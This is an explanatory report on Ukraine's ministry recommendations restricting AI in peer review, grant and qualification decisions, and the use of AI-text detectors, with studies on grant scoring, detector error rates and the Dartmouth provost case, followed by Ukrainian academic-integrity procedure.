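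NeurIPS is testing a more controlled arrangement in 2026. Volunteers review papers without AI, with a chatbot that the conference provides, or with the same chatbot and structured guidance on using it. The organisers log every exchange, so they can see what the AI did without relying on reviewers' memories or a detector.

The ministry addresses its ban to reviewers, so it is unclear whether an editor may order a separate AI report. On a strict reading, any AI assessment of a manuscript is forbidden. On a narrower reading, an editor may add a labelled AI report without a score, because the human referees still assess the whole paper. The narrower reading fits the reasons for the ban better if the authors know about the AI report and the journal keeps the manuscript private.

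## AI in decisions on qualifications and funding

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation forbids researchers to involve AI in decisions about qualifications or funding. The ministry's announcement doesn't define "qualifications" or "funding", and its verb, залучати ("to involve" or "to bring in"), is broad. Taken literally, the ban covers both a panel member who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and a funder that lets AI choose who receives funding.

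"Funding" most obviously means research grants, but "qualifications" could mean several things. Under Article 2 of the Law on Academic Integrity, academic activity includes the award of degrees and academic titles, the assignment of qualification categories, elections to the national academies and the periodic appraisal of researchers. Careers depend on all of these, so it would be sensible for an institution to apply the ban to each.

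The Law provides a possible way to distinguish these decisions from the automated grading that the ministry accepted in 2025. Article 1 lists coursework separately from "qualification work" (кваліфікаційна робота), such as the thesis a student submits for a degree. On that basis, a university could let AI help mark coursework but not degree theses.

The ministry addresses the ban to researchers, who make such decisions only when they sit on a council or panel. Grant officers and university administrators are the most likely to buy software that sorts applications, but they may not be researchers.

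### Who decides in Ukraine

Specialised academic councils, made up of researchers in the field, award doctoral degrees. The National Agency for Higher Education Quality Assurance (NAQA) accredits study programmes. The National Research Foundation distributes state grants through competitions in which experts assess the applications.

NAQA was among the Law's initiators. When parliament adopted the Law, NAQA said it clarified the agency's mandate, but NAQA did not mention AI. Article 10 leaves integrity policies for expert work to legislation and to the internal acts of the bodies that engage the experts. The foundation could therefore add the ministry's ban to its rules for reviewers, and universities could do the same for their councils.

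At least one research institute had its own rules before the ministry published the recommendations. The Institute of Mathematical Machines and Systems Problems, part of the National Academy of Sciences, adopted a regulation in May 2026 on AI in management as well as in research and teaching.

### Duties under Articles 9 to 11

Article 9 gives everyone the right to a fair assessment of their academic results. Assessors must take all the measures that legislation and internal acts prescribe to ensure that an assessment:

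- follows requirements, procedures and clear criteria published in advance;
- uses methods and tools capable of achieving its purpose;
- involves no unauthorised help, and no advantage or obstacle outside the rules;
- is free from conflicts of interest, prejudice and discrimination.

A panel member who uses an untested chatbot to score a proposal most clearly risks breaching the duty on tools, because nobody has established that the chatbot can tell a strong proposal from a weak one. A model trained on past winners is hard to reconcile with published criteria, because it gives higher scores to proposals that resemble those winners, and no call for proposals lists that resemblance as a criterion. Article 9 also forbids assessing personal characteristics that are not part of the published requirements, but a model given a whole CV may respond to the applicant's name or university without anyone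 noticing.

Article 10 requires experts who review projects or help run competitions to follow the Law's values and principles. Article 11 requires organisers of competitions to give all participants equal conditions at every stage and to publish clear rules beforehand. The Law's definition of a competition is broad enough to cover both research grants and school olympiads, though Article 11's references to juries and "competition tasks" suit olympiads better.

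None of these articles mentions AI. A funder that tested its software, checked it for bias and described it in the published rules could probably satisfy all three and still go against the ministry's advice.

### Four steps of a grant competition

**Eligibility.** A program can check that an application arrived on time, has its attachments and stays within the budget limit. Failing the check can disqualify an application, but the rules are public, and an applicant can point to an attachment that the program missed. If a person confirms each rejection, the check counts as decision support.

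Some funders also screen proposals for content. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI before peer review to find biomedical proposals that are unlikely to succeed. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, presented the scheme as a pilot and discussed its ethics in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024).

The foundation trained its model on successful applications from earlier years, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. In the 2025 round, the scheme's third year, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications (17%) as having a low chance of success. People then give the flagged proposals a fast-track review to catch mistakes, according to Thelwall, Pride and colleagues' *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026).

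An applicant whom the software flags gets a quick check instead of the full review that others get. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on involving AI in funding decisions, even though a person makes the final decision.

**Matching reviewers.** La Caixa also uses AI to match proposals with reviewers, which can affect the result. Thelwall and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers are harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, so an applicant matched with a close specialist is at a disadvantage to one matched with a generalist. A funder can limit this by having staff approve the matches and check them for conflicts of interest. With that control, matching should be compatible with the ban.

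**Scoring.** UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain, gave Thelwall and colleagues 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023. Two calls were in economic and social research and two in engineering and physical sciences. The researchers ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a secure environment without internet access. They compared the models' rankings with those of UKRI's reviewers and panel members.

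The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. It scored each application ten times with varied prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. In the table, 1 means two rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Rank correlation | Initial reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Between individual people | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Between the model and an individual | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Between the model and the people's average | 0.26 | 0.17 |

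The model agreed with a typical reviewer almost as well as two reviewers agreed with each other, mainly because reviewers agreed little. It did much worse against panel members. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists use the scale more consistently, but panellists had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably brought their own scores closer together.

The test may underestimate AI. The researchers had only the sections on vision and approach, while the reviewers also saw those on the team, ethics, data and costs. Gemma 3 is a medium-sized model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

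A funder could use the model's raw scores to rank applications but not to apply a fixed pass mark, because the model rated nearly everything as fairly good. In one call, its scores averaged 4.86 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, while reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83.

If a funder relied on such a ranking alone and discarded the lowest 17% of applications, the share that la Caixa flagged, it would lose about one in twelve of the applications in the reviewers' top fifth. This rough estimate assumes that the scores follow a roughly normal distribution. In a round of 714, the funder would lose about 12 of 143 strong applications, compared with about 24 if it discarded applications at random. La Caixa's own error rate may be quite different, because it trained its model for the task and has people check the result.

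An AI score at this step breaks the ban whenever it counts towards the outcome, even if a panel meets later. UKRI does not shortlist applications with low average scores from reviewers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has at least three reviewers score each application. The group then generally discusses only the top half, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The preliminary scores therefore largely decide the outcome for the other half.

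**Final ranking.** A UKRI panel agrees on a final score for each application and ranks the applications without knowing how many will be funded. At NIH, staff weigh the scores and critiques against the relevant institute's priorities and budget, then propose a funding plan to its leaders. Letting AI draw up the ranking or the funding plan would clearly break the ban.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) suggests a smaller role for the models in breaking ties. In the paper's test, models scored Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts'. A tie-break at the cut-off decides who gets the grant. Some funders instead draw lots among the proposals that pass a quality threshold. A lottery doesn't explain the choice either, but every applicant in it has the same chance, and nobody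 mistakes the result for a judgement of quality.

### What NIH and the ERC allow

In June 2023, NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI because of concerns about confidentiality. AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used", according to the notice quoted in AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023).

NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May. It also accepts no more than six applications a year per principal investigator, partly because more are being generated with AI. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) had warned that a rapid series of applications from one person could unfairly strain the review system. By contrast, La Caixa uses AI to cope with hundreds of applications.

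NIH will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, because it expects them to contain the applicants' own ideas. Article 11 of the Ukrainian Law similarly requires participants in a competition to present only their own work unless an internal act allows help. A Ukrainian funder should say in its call whether this rule permits AI translation and editing, which the ministry considers safe.

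The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, has more detailed rules for reviewers. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bases them on the same two principles as the ministry's rules for manuscript reviewers, confidentiality and non-delegation. Reviewers may not use a model, even one running on their own computer, to summarise the proposal in place of reading it, to judge its novelty or to draft a review for later editing.

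Reviewers may use AI to search for information on the proposal's topic and to polish or translate their reports, if they disclose nothing confidential. They may also have a secure tool expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, although the ERC would rather have the bullet points. They must not ask AI whether a review has missed anything important, because deciding what is important is part of the evaluation. This rule is stricter than it needs to be. A reviewer who has already reached a judgement could consider a suggested omission and reject it, just as ICLR's reviewers could ignore the AI comments on their drafts.

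The ERC's distinction between finding information and evaluating a proposal would still be a good basis for Ukrainian rules, since the ministry's word "involve" gives panel members no such guidance. But the ERC's guidelines are for panel members and reviewers, and the NIH ban is for peer reviewers. A funder that wants its own staff to screen applications with AI, as la Caixa does, needs a separate rule.

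### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act is less restrictive about some comparable decisions. Ukraine's education ministry noted in 2024 draft recommendations for schools that the Act treats automated decisions on access to education as high-risk, for example when software assesses whether an applicant meets the entry requirements. The Act's high-risk list also includes systems for recruiting and promoting staff, which could cover software that ranks candidates for a university post, but it does not include research grants.

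A high-risk system is legal if its developer and user meet certain duties, such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Act does not bind Ukraine directly, because Ukraine is not a member state. The Ukrainian ministry's ban goes further than the Act by rejecting any AI involvement in these decisions, at least as the announcement words it.

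### Whether the ban is justified

Human review is not very reliable. UKRI's reviewers had a correlation of only 0.24 with each other, and Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of 4,000 social science proposals that found a correlation of 0.2. Reviewing is also slow and takes specialists away from their own research. Thelwall and colleagues think AI scores are too weak to replace the final panel but might replace one of the initial reviewers or identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

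Human reviewers can be biased as well as inconsistent. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported that reviewers of the Swedish applications Sandström used had rated women lower than men with similar publication records.

The same case supports the ban. If the Swedish council had trained a model on its past decisions, the model could have learned to mark women down and applied that bias to every proposal. A prejudiced reviewer affects only the proposals they read, and other reviewers may disagree. AI can also help to find bias, as Thelwall and colleagues suggest, if a funder compares the AI's scores with the reviewers' and has a person investigate large differences. The ministry's wording seems to rule this out too, unless the funder does it after making the awards.

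Applicants also need to be given reasons for a decision that they can respond to. NIH gives them the reviewers' written critiques and, for discussed applications, a summary of the discussion. An average of ten model scores does not come from a single line of reasoning. The model can write a justification on request, but the justification may not describe how the score was produced, so an applicant who refutes it may not have found the error in the score.

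Supporters of AI screening point out that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person is willing to overrule the software. Someone who sees "low chance of success" before opening a proposal may read it looking for faults. Few AAAI reviewers said that an AI review changed their minds, but those AI reviews contained no scores. A funder could test its human checkers by mixing unflagged proposals with flagged ones without telling them which are which.

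The ban is easiest to defend for qualifications. A council that awards a doctorate judges one thesis at a time and can question the candidate, so AI would save it little time, and a wrong decision could undo years of someone's work. In funding, the ministry is right to exclude AI scores and rankings that affect who gets a grant, because the tested models' output matched panels' judgments poorly. But funders should explicitly exempt formal checks and reviewer matching under staff control from the ban.

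The National Research Foundation could still test whether AI screening works by running a model on completed competitions, as UKRI allowed Thelwall and colleagues to do, and counting how many funded projects the model would have discarded. The ban, even read literally, would allow this because no applicant's grant would depend on the result.

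## AI-text detectors as grounds for rejection

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation does not accept AI-text detector results as the only ground for rejecting a work, but editors and universities may still buy detectors, run them on every submission and consider the results.

The rule covers rejection and leaves smaller steps open, such as asking the author a question or holding a paper back from review. An honest author can answer a question with little trouble, so a detector score should be enough to justify asking one. The ministry wrote "readings" and "detectors" in the plural, so an editor who gets the same result from a second program still has only detector readings.

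A detector's score can mislead an editor in two ways. The detector may be wrong about who wrote the text, or it may correctly detect AI use that was permitted. Better software reduces only the first problem.

### How detectors work

The oldest method measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the detector averages the results:

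H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). A low H means the model could easily have predicted the text, which suggests that a similar model wrote it. Many studies report perplexity, which rises with H.

Scientific prose is hard to classify with this method. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports H for Czech texts. Human texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30, and AI texts modelled on them averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts that students at Charles University wrote before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, much closer to the AI texts. A cut-off halfway between 3.30 and 2.14 would mark most of those abstracts as AI-written.

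Most commercial detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI versions so that the program learns differences in style rather than subject. A classifier can still fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple one that was right about 99% of the time on texts like its training data, but it marked 80.2% of the old thesis abstracts as AI-written. Plagramme, a commercial detector, marked 4% of them.

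To watermark text, the developer of a language model changes how the model chooses words so that its output contains a hidden statistical pattern. A program given the pattern can then look for it. Гоголь (2025), a thesis on detecting AI-written Ukrainian, points out that this requires the developer's cooperation. A journal therefore cannot use watermarks to check text from a model that has none, and a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text.

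Since 2026 an editor can also ask a leading chatbot whether AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the latest models match specialised detectors and can explain their answers with quotations. The explanation helps an editor see what to check, but it is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same model as the verdict. Uploading a manuscript to a chatbot or an online detector also raises the same confidentiality problem as in peer review.

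Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit, explains that the balance between false accusations and missed AI texts depends on this choice. Editors also need to know that "96% AI-written" may mean that the program attributes 96% of the text to AI, which is different from a 96% probability that the author broke a rule.

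### Why a small error rate can matter

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts and AI wrote 100 of them. Its detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the other 900. That makes 135 flagged manuscripts, 90 written by AI and 45 by people. A third of the flagged authors are therefore innocent, even though the detector flags only 5% of human-written manuscripts.

If the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the detector wrongly flags four or five manuscripts, about one in twenty of all those it flags. These figures also depend on how common AI-written manuscripts are, as the table shows.

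| AI-written manuscripts per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged authors who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 18 | 4.9 | 21% |

A journal that rarely receives AI-written papers should trust a detector's flag less than a journal that receives many, even if both use the same detector. Neither journal knows how many AI-written papers it receives, so editors can only estimate how many authors are wrongly flagged.

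### Accuracy on English text

The best detectors now have a much lower false-positive rate than the 0.5% in the example, at least on ordinary English. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English documents and it flagged none. It caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human document. With no errors in 9,687 documents, Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, if a tenth of manuscripts were AI-written, only about one flagged author in 300 would be innocent. One of the researchers, Emi, works at Pangram, but smaller tests have had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

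The choice of detector still matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982 out of 1, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than its score suggests but also flagged more human text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram reported AI while GPTZero reported a human author.

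The risk of a false positive also depends on the label, since Pangram and GPTZero can call a text "mixed" as well as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but false positives became much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI. For GPTZero, they rose about tenfold once the researchers also accepted low-confidence results. An editor who treats "mixed" as proof of AI use loses much of the accuracy that the vendor advertises.

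In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test for journals. They ran 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology through the detectors Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. They then had a Gemini model improve the prose of each abstract or write a new one from the article, and put the results through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

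| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts with AI-improved prose | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after humanising | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Nobody knows how many of the 2023–25 originals were written with the help of AI, so those flags are not necessarily mistakes. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary go with higher scores, which might put theologians at a disadvantage. But Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from ten years earlier, when theologians also used long words. Many of the recent flags therefore probably reflect real AI use, though perhaps only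 for editing.

The result in the last row of the table is a problem for any journal that relies on detectors. An author who openly has a chatbot polish a paper is likely to get a high AI score, while someone who has AI write the paper and then uses a humaniser will probably pass. Newer detectors may catch more humanised text, but humanisers will also improve.

### Writers whose first language is not English

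In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors marked 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. The Chinese students used a smaller vocabulary, which made their essays more predictable.

That figure comes from old software and is no longer a fair estimate of the risk. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays, and it flagged 23.1% of those by the Chinese students and none of those by the Americans. The gap is smaller but still far too large for a journal to ignore. Plagramme's scores had almost no relation to how predictable the text was, so something else must have caused its errors. The test did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and their low error rates on English in general do not establish how often they wrongly flag non-native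 writers.

In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by foreign learners and 1% of those by Czech schoolchildren, too small a difference to mean much. Learners make many grammatical errors because Czech words have so many endings, and these errors make their writing less predictable. Ukrainian has similarly complex endings, so the same might hold for people who write it as a second language, but this needs testing.

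### The missing tests on Ukrainian

Detectors that work well in English may not work as well in Ukrainian. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts from their false-positive figures. Turnitin, a widely used checking service, supports AI detection in seven languages, but Ukrainian is not one of them.

*MultiSocial* (2024) tested Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on social-media posts, including some in Ukrainian. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Binoculars scored between 0.54 and 0.70 on Ukrainian and between 0.71 and 0.92 on English, depending on which model had written the AI posts. Приходченко and colleagues tested detectors on academic texts, focusing on students' qualifying papers. They reported significant difficulties with Ukrainian and found that translation affects accuracy. Гоголь warned that most commercial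 detectors target English and ignore Ukrainian grammar and style, which creates a risk of false positives.

An editor needs the false-positive rate of a current commercial detector on Ukrainian scientific papers to do the base-rate calculation. No such figure seems to have been published.

In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages that people had written before ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them. Another flagged none, but it also caught no AI text, so a low false-positive rate alone does not make a detector useful. Ozaman calculated that if AI had written 5% of submissions, 97% of the first detector's flags would fall on honest writers. Kazakh is unrelated to Ukrainian, and commercial tools may do better than free ones, but an institution that downloads a detector and uses it on an unsupported language runs the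 same kind of risk.

Detectors can make more errors on short texts. One of the free detectors wrongly flagged 25.5% of the full Kazakh passages, which were mostly 120 to 320 words long, but 87.6% when Ozaman cut passages to their first 50 words. The error rate of a classifier that Ozaman trained on Kazakh rose from 7.6% to 24.4%, partly because the AI examples in its training data were shorter than the human ones. The detector with the highest error rate made fewer errors on the shortened passages. It would still be unwise to judge a paper on one suspicious paragraph.

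A Ukrainian journal could measure its detector's error rate by running it on papers the journal published before November 2022. If the detector flagged none of 300, the true rate for similar papers would probably be below 1%. Checking 300 articles of 4,000 words would cost about $600 at the price Desai and colleagues give for Pangram, 5 cents per 100 words. The journal should also include some AI-written texts to check that the detector catches anything. The result may be slightly too favourable if the detector's developers trained it on the same papers.

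### Text that AI edited or translated with permission

When the imaginary ecologist Olena Marchenko has ChatGPT translate her paper, ChatGPT chooses nearly every English word, so a detector that marks the paper as AI-written is correct about the wording. But rejecting the paper for that reason would punish her for a use of AI that the ministry allows and that she has disclosed.

Karr and colleagues did not test translation, but their figures for AI-improved prose suggest how common this problem could be. They asked the model to rewrite each abstract with at least some changes, which is more than correcting commas, so authors who use AI only for spelling probably face a lower risk. Detectors and test collections also differ in what they count as AI text. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, while some test collections count any text that has passed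 through a language model as AI prose.

For the same reason, detectors cannot enforce a rule that lets referees use AI to polish their reports but not to write them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* makes this argument.

Newer tools try to identify who supplied the ideas, separately from who wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues tested this on documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3% of cases, and IdeaLens, a specialised detector, did so in 93.4%. This is promising for authors like Marchenko. However, the researchers defined ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims and their order. A scientific paper also depends on choices such as which statistical test to use, and the text may not show who made them.

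### StrikePlagiarism and checks in Ukraine

Ukrainian institutions already check texts for copying, and the portal of the National Repository of Academic Texts has a tool for finding matching passages. They can also use StrikePlagiarism, a commercial system that compares a work with journals, repositories and web pages and estimates whether AI wrote it.

These two results deserve different treatment because an editor can check a finding of copying by comparing the passages with the source and seeing whether the author used quotation marks. A finding of AI writing can't be confirmed this way because there is no original to compare. If a university prints both percentages in one report, a busy committee may treat them as equally reliable.

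In *Global AI Detection & Plagiarism Prevention Standard*, StrikePlagiarism advertises accuracy above 98% and a false-positive rate below 1% across more than 30 languages. These are the vendor's own figures, and an average over 30 languages is weak evidence of how well the detector works on Ukrainian. In the example of 1,000 manuscripts, about one in eleven flagged authors would be innocent even if the false-positive rate were exactly 1%.

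StrikePlagiarism also trains its users. Коваленко announced its webinar of 24 September 2026, which was to cover AI-modified texts, hidden manipulation, the new Ukrainian legislation and how to interpret results correctly. Such training is useful, but a vendor has little reason to emphasize its product's errors. Universities should ask StrikePlagiarism for its false-positive rate on Ukrainian papers in each field and on texts that AI has only edited or translated.

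### The Dartmouth provost's column

A dispute at Dartmouth College in the United States shows how much an AI-detector score can contribute to an investigation. In August 2026 the college's provost, Santiago Schnell, published a column in *The Washington Post* about AI cheating at universities. The news outlet Semafor ran the column through the detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-written. Schnell replied that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the column came from his own thinking, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

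The student newspaper then checked more of his work. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported a median of 96% AI-written text in his 2026 publications. Pangram rated his writing from before ChatGPT as human. This comparison was better evidence than the first score because it made it unlikely that his usual style alone had triggered the detector.

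The scores gave Dartmouth good reason to ask questions, but they could not show whose ideas the column contained, what each publisher allowed, or whether Schnell had told his editors. He had already admitted using AI, so the main dispute was over how much he had used it and whether he should have disclosed it.

Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) relied on emails, publishers' policies and logs from the college's own Claude service. The committee, which Dartmouth's president appointed, did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide. The logs showed that, for a chemistry paper, Schnell asked Claude to correct the manuscript files, fix code, produce figures and write a mock referee's report. The publisher required authors to disclose such use, but Schnell had not. When he wrote to the journal in October, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

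The committee concluded that Schnell had broken the AI rules of at least two publications, including the newspaper's, and had not been forthcoming. He resigned on 28 October (Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*). Much of what he did with the chemistry paper, such as editing and preparing code, resembles the Ukrainian ministry's safe scenarios. He was at fault mainly for not disclosing his AI use and not being candid about it, which no detector measures.

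On 3 November, Коваленко summarised an earlier article about the dispute for Ukrainian academics and cautioned that detectors can produce false positives. That is true in general, but the committee had already reached its findings without using a detector.

The case also has limits as a model. The committee could read the Claude logs because the college ran the service, and Schnell did not hand over the logs of his personal accounts. The committee concentrated on works for which it had records, so it did not determine how he had written the rest. A Ukrainian journal usually has no access to an author's chat history and would have to ask for it.

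### Evidence beyond the score

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history, any disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. Drafts are especially useful for translated papers. Marchenko's Ukrainian manuscript would explain both the high score and why a complete English text suddenly appeared in her files.

A version history shows whether a text grew over weeks or was added in a few large blocks. Editors should read it cautiously, because some people write offline and paste in the result, and a dishonest author could retype a chatbot's answer or have an agent imitate gradual writing.

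An interview tests whether the author understands the work. An editor could ask why the author excluded certain measurements, or what result would have changed the conclusion. Interviews with Ukrainian authors should be in Ukrainian, because an editor cannot tell from hesitant English who did the research. Someone who answers well may still have let AI write the text, but any remaining problem then probably concerns disclosure rather than understanding.

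False references, figures that do not match the data, and code that does not produce the reported results are stronger grounds for rejection than a detector's score. They justify rejection whether a person or an AI wrote the text, so the score then hardly matters.

Many honest authors delete old drafts, so a university that treated missing drafts as the second ground, alongside a detector score, would in practice punish people for the score. If the author gives a plausible account and the editor finds nothing wrong with the paper, the journal should review it as usual. An editor can always find another reason to reject a paper, such as poor fit with the journal, so the ministry's rule will protect authors better if journals record when they used a detector and what else they relied on.

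## How breaches are handled under Ukrainian law

An institution can punish a researcher who ignores the ministry's recommendations only if the same conduct violates the Law on Academic Integrity. Article 20 of that law allows academic liability only for conduct that broke a requirement or prohibition in force at the time, and the ministry's advice does not create requirements or prohibitions.

### The list of violations

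Article 18 lists 13 kinds of violation:

1. handing over one's work for publication under another person's name
2. academic plagiarism
3. naming someone as an author who took no part in the work
4. self-plagiarism
5. fabrication
6. falsification
7. dishonest use of AI-generated results
8. dishonest assessment
9. failing to complete a task independently
10. unauthorised help
11. academic sabotage, which means obstructing another person's rights or interests in academic life
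12. inducing someone to commit a violation
13. violations by institutions, such as ignoring a report without good reason

Undeclared AI use is an explicitly named violation. Under Article 29, authors can avoid this violation by declaring the generated results in the work or its accompanying materials.

Treating undeclared AI use as a separate violation affects the penalty. The draft Law counted undeclared AI text as academic plagiarism, for which a university can revoke a degree years later. The adopted Law defines plagiarism as taking a result or text from another person, so using a chatbot's text is not in itself plagiarism. A researcher can still commit both violations if the chatbot reproduces a published passage and the paper doesn't cite the source.

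The ministry's bans on AI in peer review and in funding decisions have weaker legal support. Article 30 covers dishonest assessment, which means knowingly breaking the requirements for an assessment so that the result is too high or too low. Those requirements can come from legislation, an internal act or the terms of a competition. A referee who has ChatGPT write a report commits this violation only if a binding rule forbids it and the report's assessment of the paper is too high or too low, which would be hard to prove.

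The Law partly supports the rule on AI-text detectors. Under Article 17, only an authorised body or person can establish a violation, and until then the researcher is presumed to have acted honestly. But Article 15 lets a publisher reject a manuscript that merely shows signs of a violation and inform the author's employer, so the presumption protects authors less against rejection than against punishment.

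### From a report to a decision

Articles 37 and 38 of the Law set out the procedure, and each institution fills in the details. An "authorised body" is a panel that the institution empowers to hear cases, and an "authorised person" is a member of its academic staff with similar powers.

1. Anyone who has evidence of a violation may report it in writing to the authorised body or person, or to the head of the institution.
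2. Within three working days, the recipient forwards the report or, if no authorised body exists, sets one up.
3. The body has 10 working days to open a case or dismiss the report, which it may do if the report contains no facts that anyone could check. It sends the accused a copy and gives at least three working days' notice of the hearing.
4. The body must reach a decision within six months of registering the report.
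5. The decision must give reasons and name both the violation and the sanction. It takes effect on publication, unless someone appeals.

The accused may attend in person or send a representative, see all the material, comment on it and take part in examining the evidence. They may also decline to give any explanation. Nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in the decision, and the body can invite experts from other institutions. If the accused admits the violation, the body decides on the sanction without examining the evidence. A student who admits a violation can receive a sanction without a hearing.

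In June 2026, Yaroslav Mudryi National Law University in Kharkiv adopted a regulation governing its commission. The commission has 13 members: 11 academics elected by the university's academic council, a doctoral student and the student ombudsman. It votes in secret, normally within 30 calendar days of receiving a report, and publishes its decisions online. It accepts anonymous reports only in exceptional cases.

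One clause requires everyone who attends a hearing to answer the commission's questions. This conflicts with the Law's right to decline to give an explanation, and the Law should prevail because an internal act cannot contradict it.

### Appeals

Both the accused and the person who reported them can appeal. In most cases the institution decides where the appeal goes. At Yaroslav Mudryi, for example, it goes to the academic council.

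Article 40 has a separate procedure for revoking a degree or academic title, which applies only to plagiarism, fabrication and falsification. The institution that awarded the degree hears the case first, with a six-month deadline. Either side then has 30 days to appeal to the quality assurance agency, NAQA, even if the institution misses that deadline.

If NAQA finds a violation, the case returns to the institution, which has 10 working days to decide in line with that finding. A further appeal goes to the institution's academic council, which votes in secret. The Law doesn't specify whether the council may depart from NAQA's finding, so a council could conceivably protect a well-connected professor.

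Universities also have a financial and professional interest in the outcome. *Порядок присудження та позбавлення ступеня доктора філософії змінили* (Волошин, 2026) describes new government rules under which a university loses the right to award PhDs in the relevant specialty for one year after a finding of plagiarism, fabrication or falsification, even when the university's own body makes the finding. The penalty encourages universities to examine work carefully before a defence, but it also discourages them from finding misconduct afterwards.

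The justice ministry (Мін’юст) objected to another part of Article 40, which exempts these cases from Ukraine's general law on administrative procedure. In *Щодо копії Закону України від 18 грудня 2025 року № 4742-IX*, a letter written before the president signed the Law, the ministry argued that losing a degree can affect someone's right to practise a profession. It added that the European Commission had warned Ukraine against new exceptions of this kind. The president signed the Law with the exception in place. The accused still has the rights in Article 37, but can't rely on the general law's guarantees on points the Law doesn't cover.

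### Sanctions

For researchers, Article 22 includes bans of one to three years on:

- sitting on academic councils or on the editorial boards of the institution's journals;
- supervising or examining degree candidates;
- leading research projects or competing for grants;
- applying for an academic title.

An institution can also reprimand or dismiss a researcher, though it is doubtful that undeclared AI use alone is grounds for dismissal. The Labour Code now allows dismissal for integrity violations "in cases determined by law". The articles on fabrication, falsification and false authorship mention dismissal, but Article 29 leaves the sanction to the institution's internal rules.

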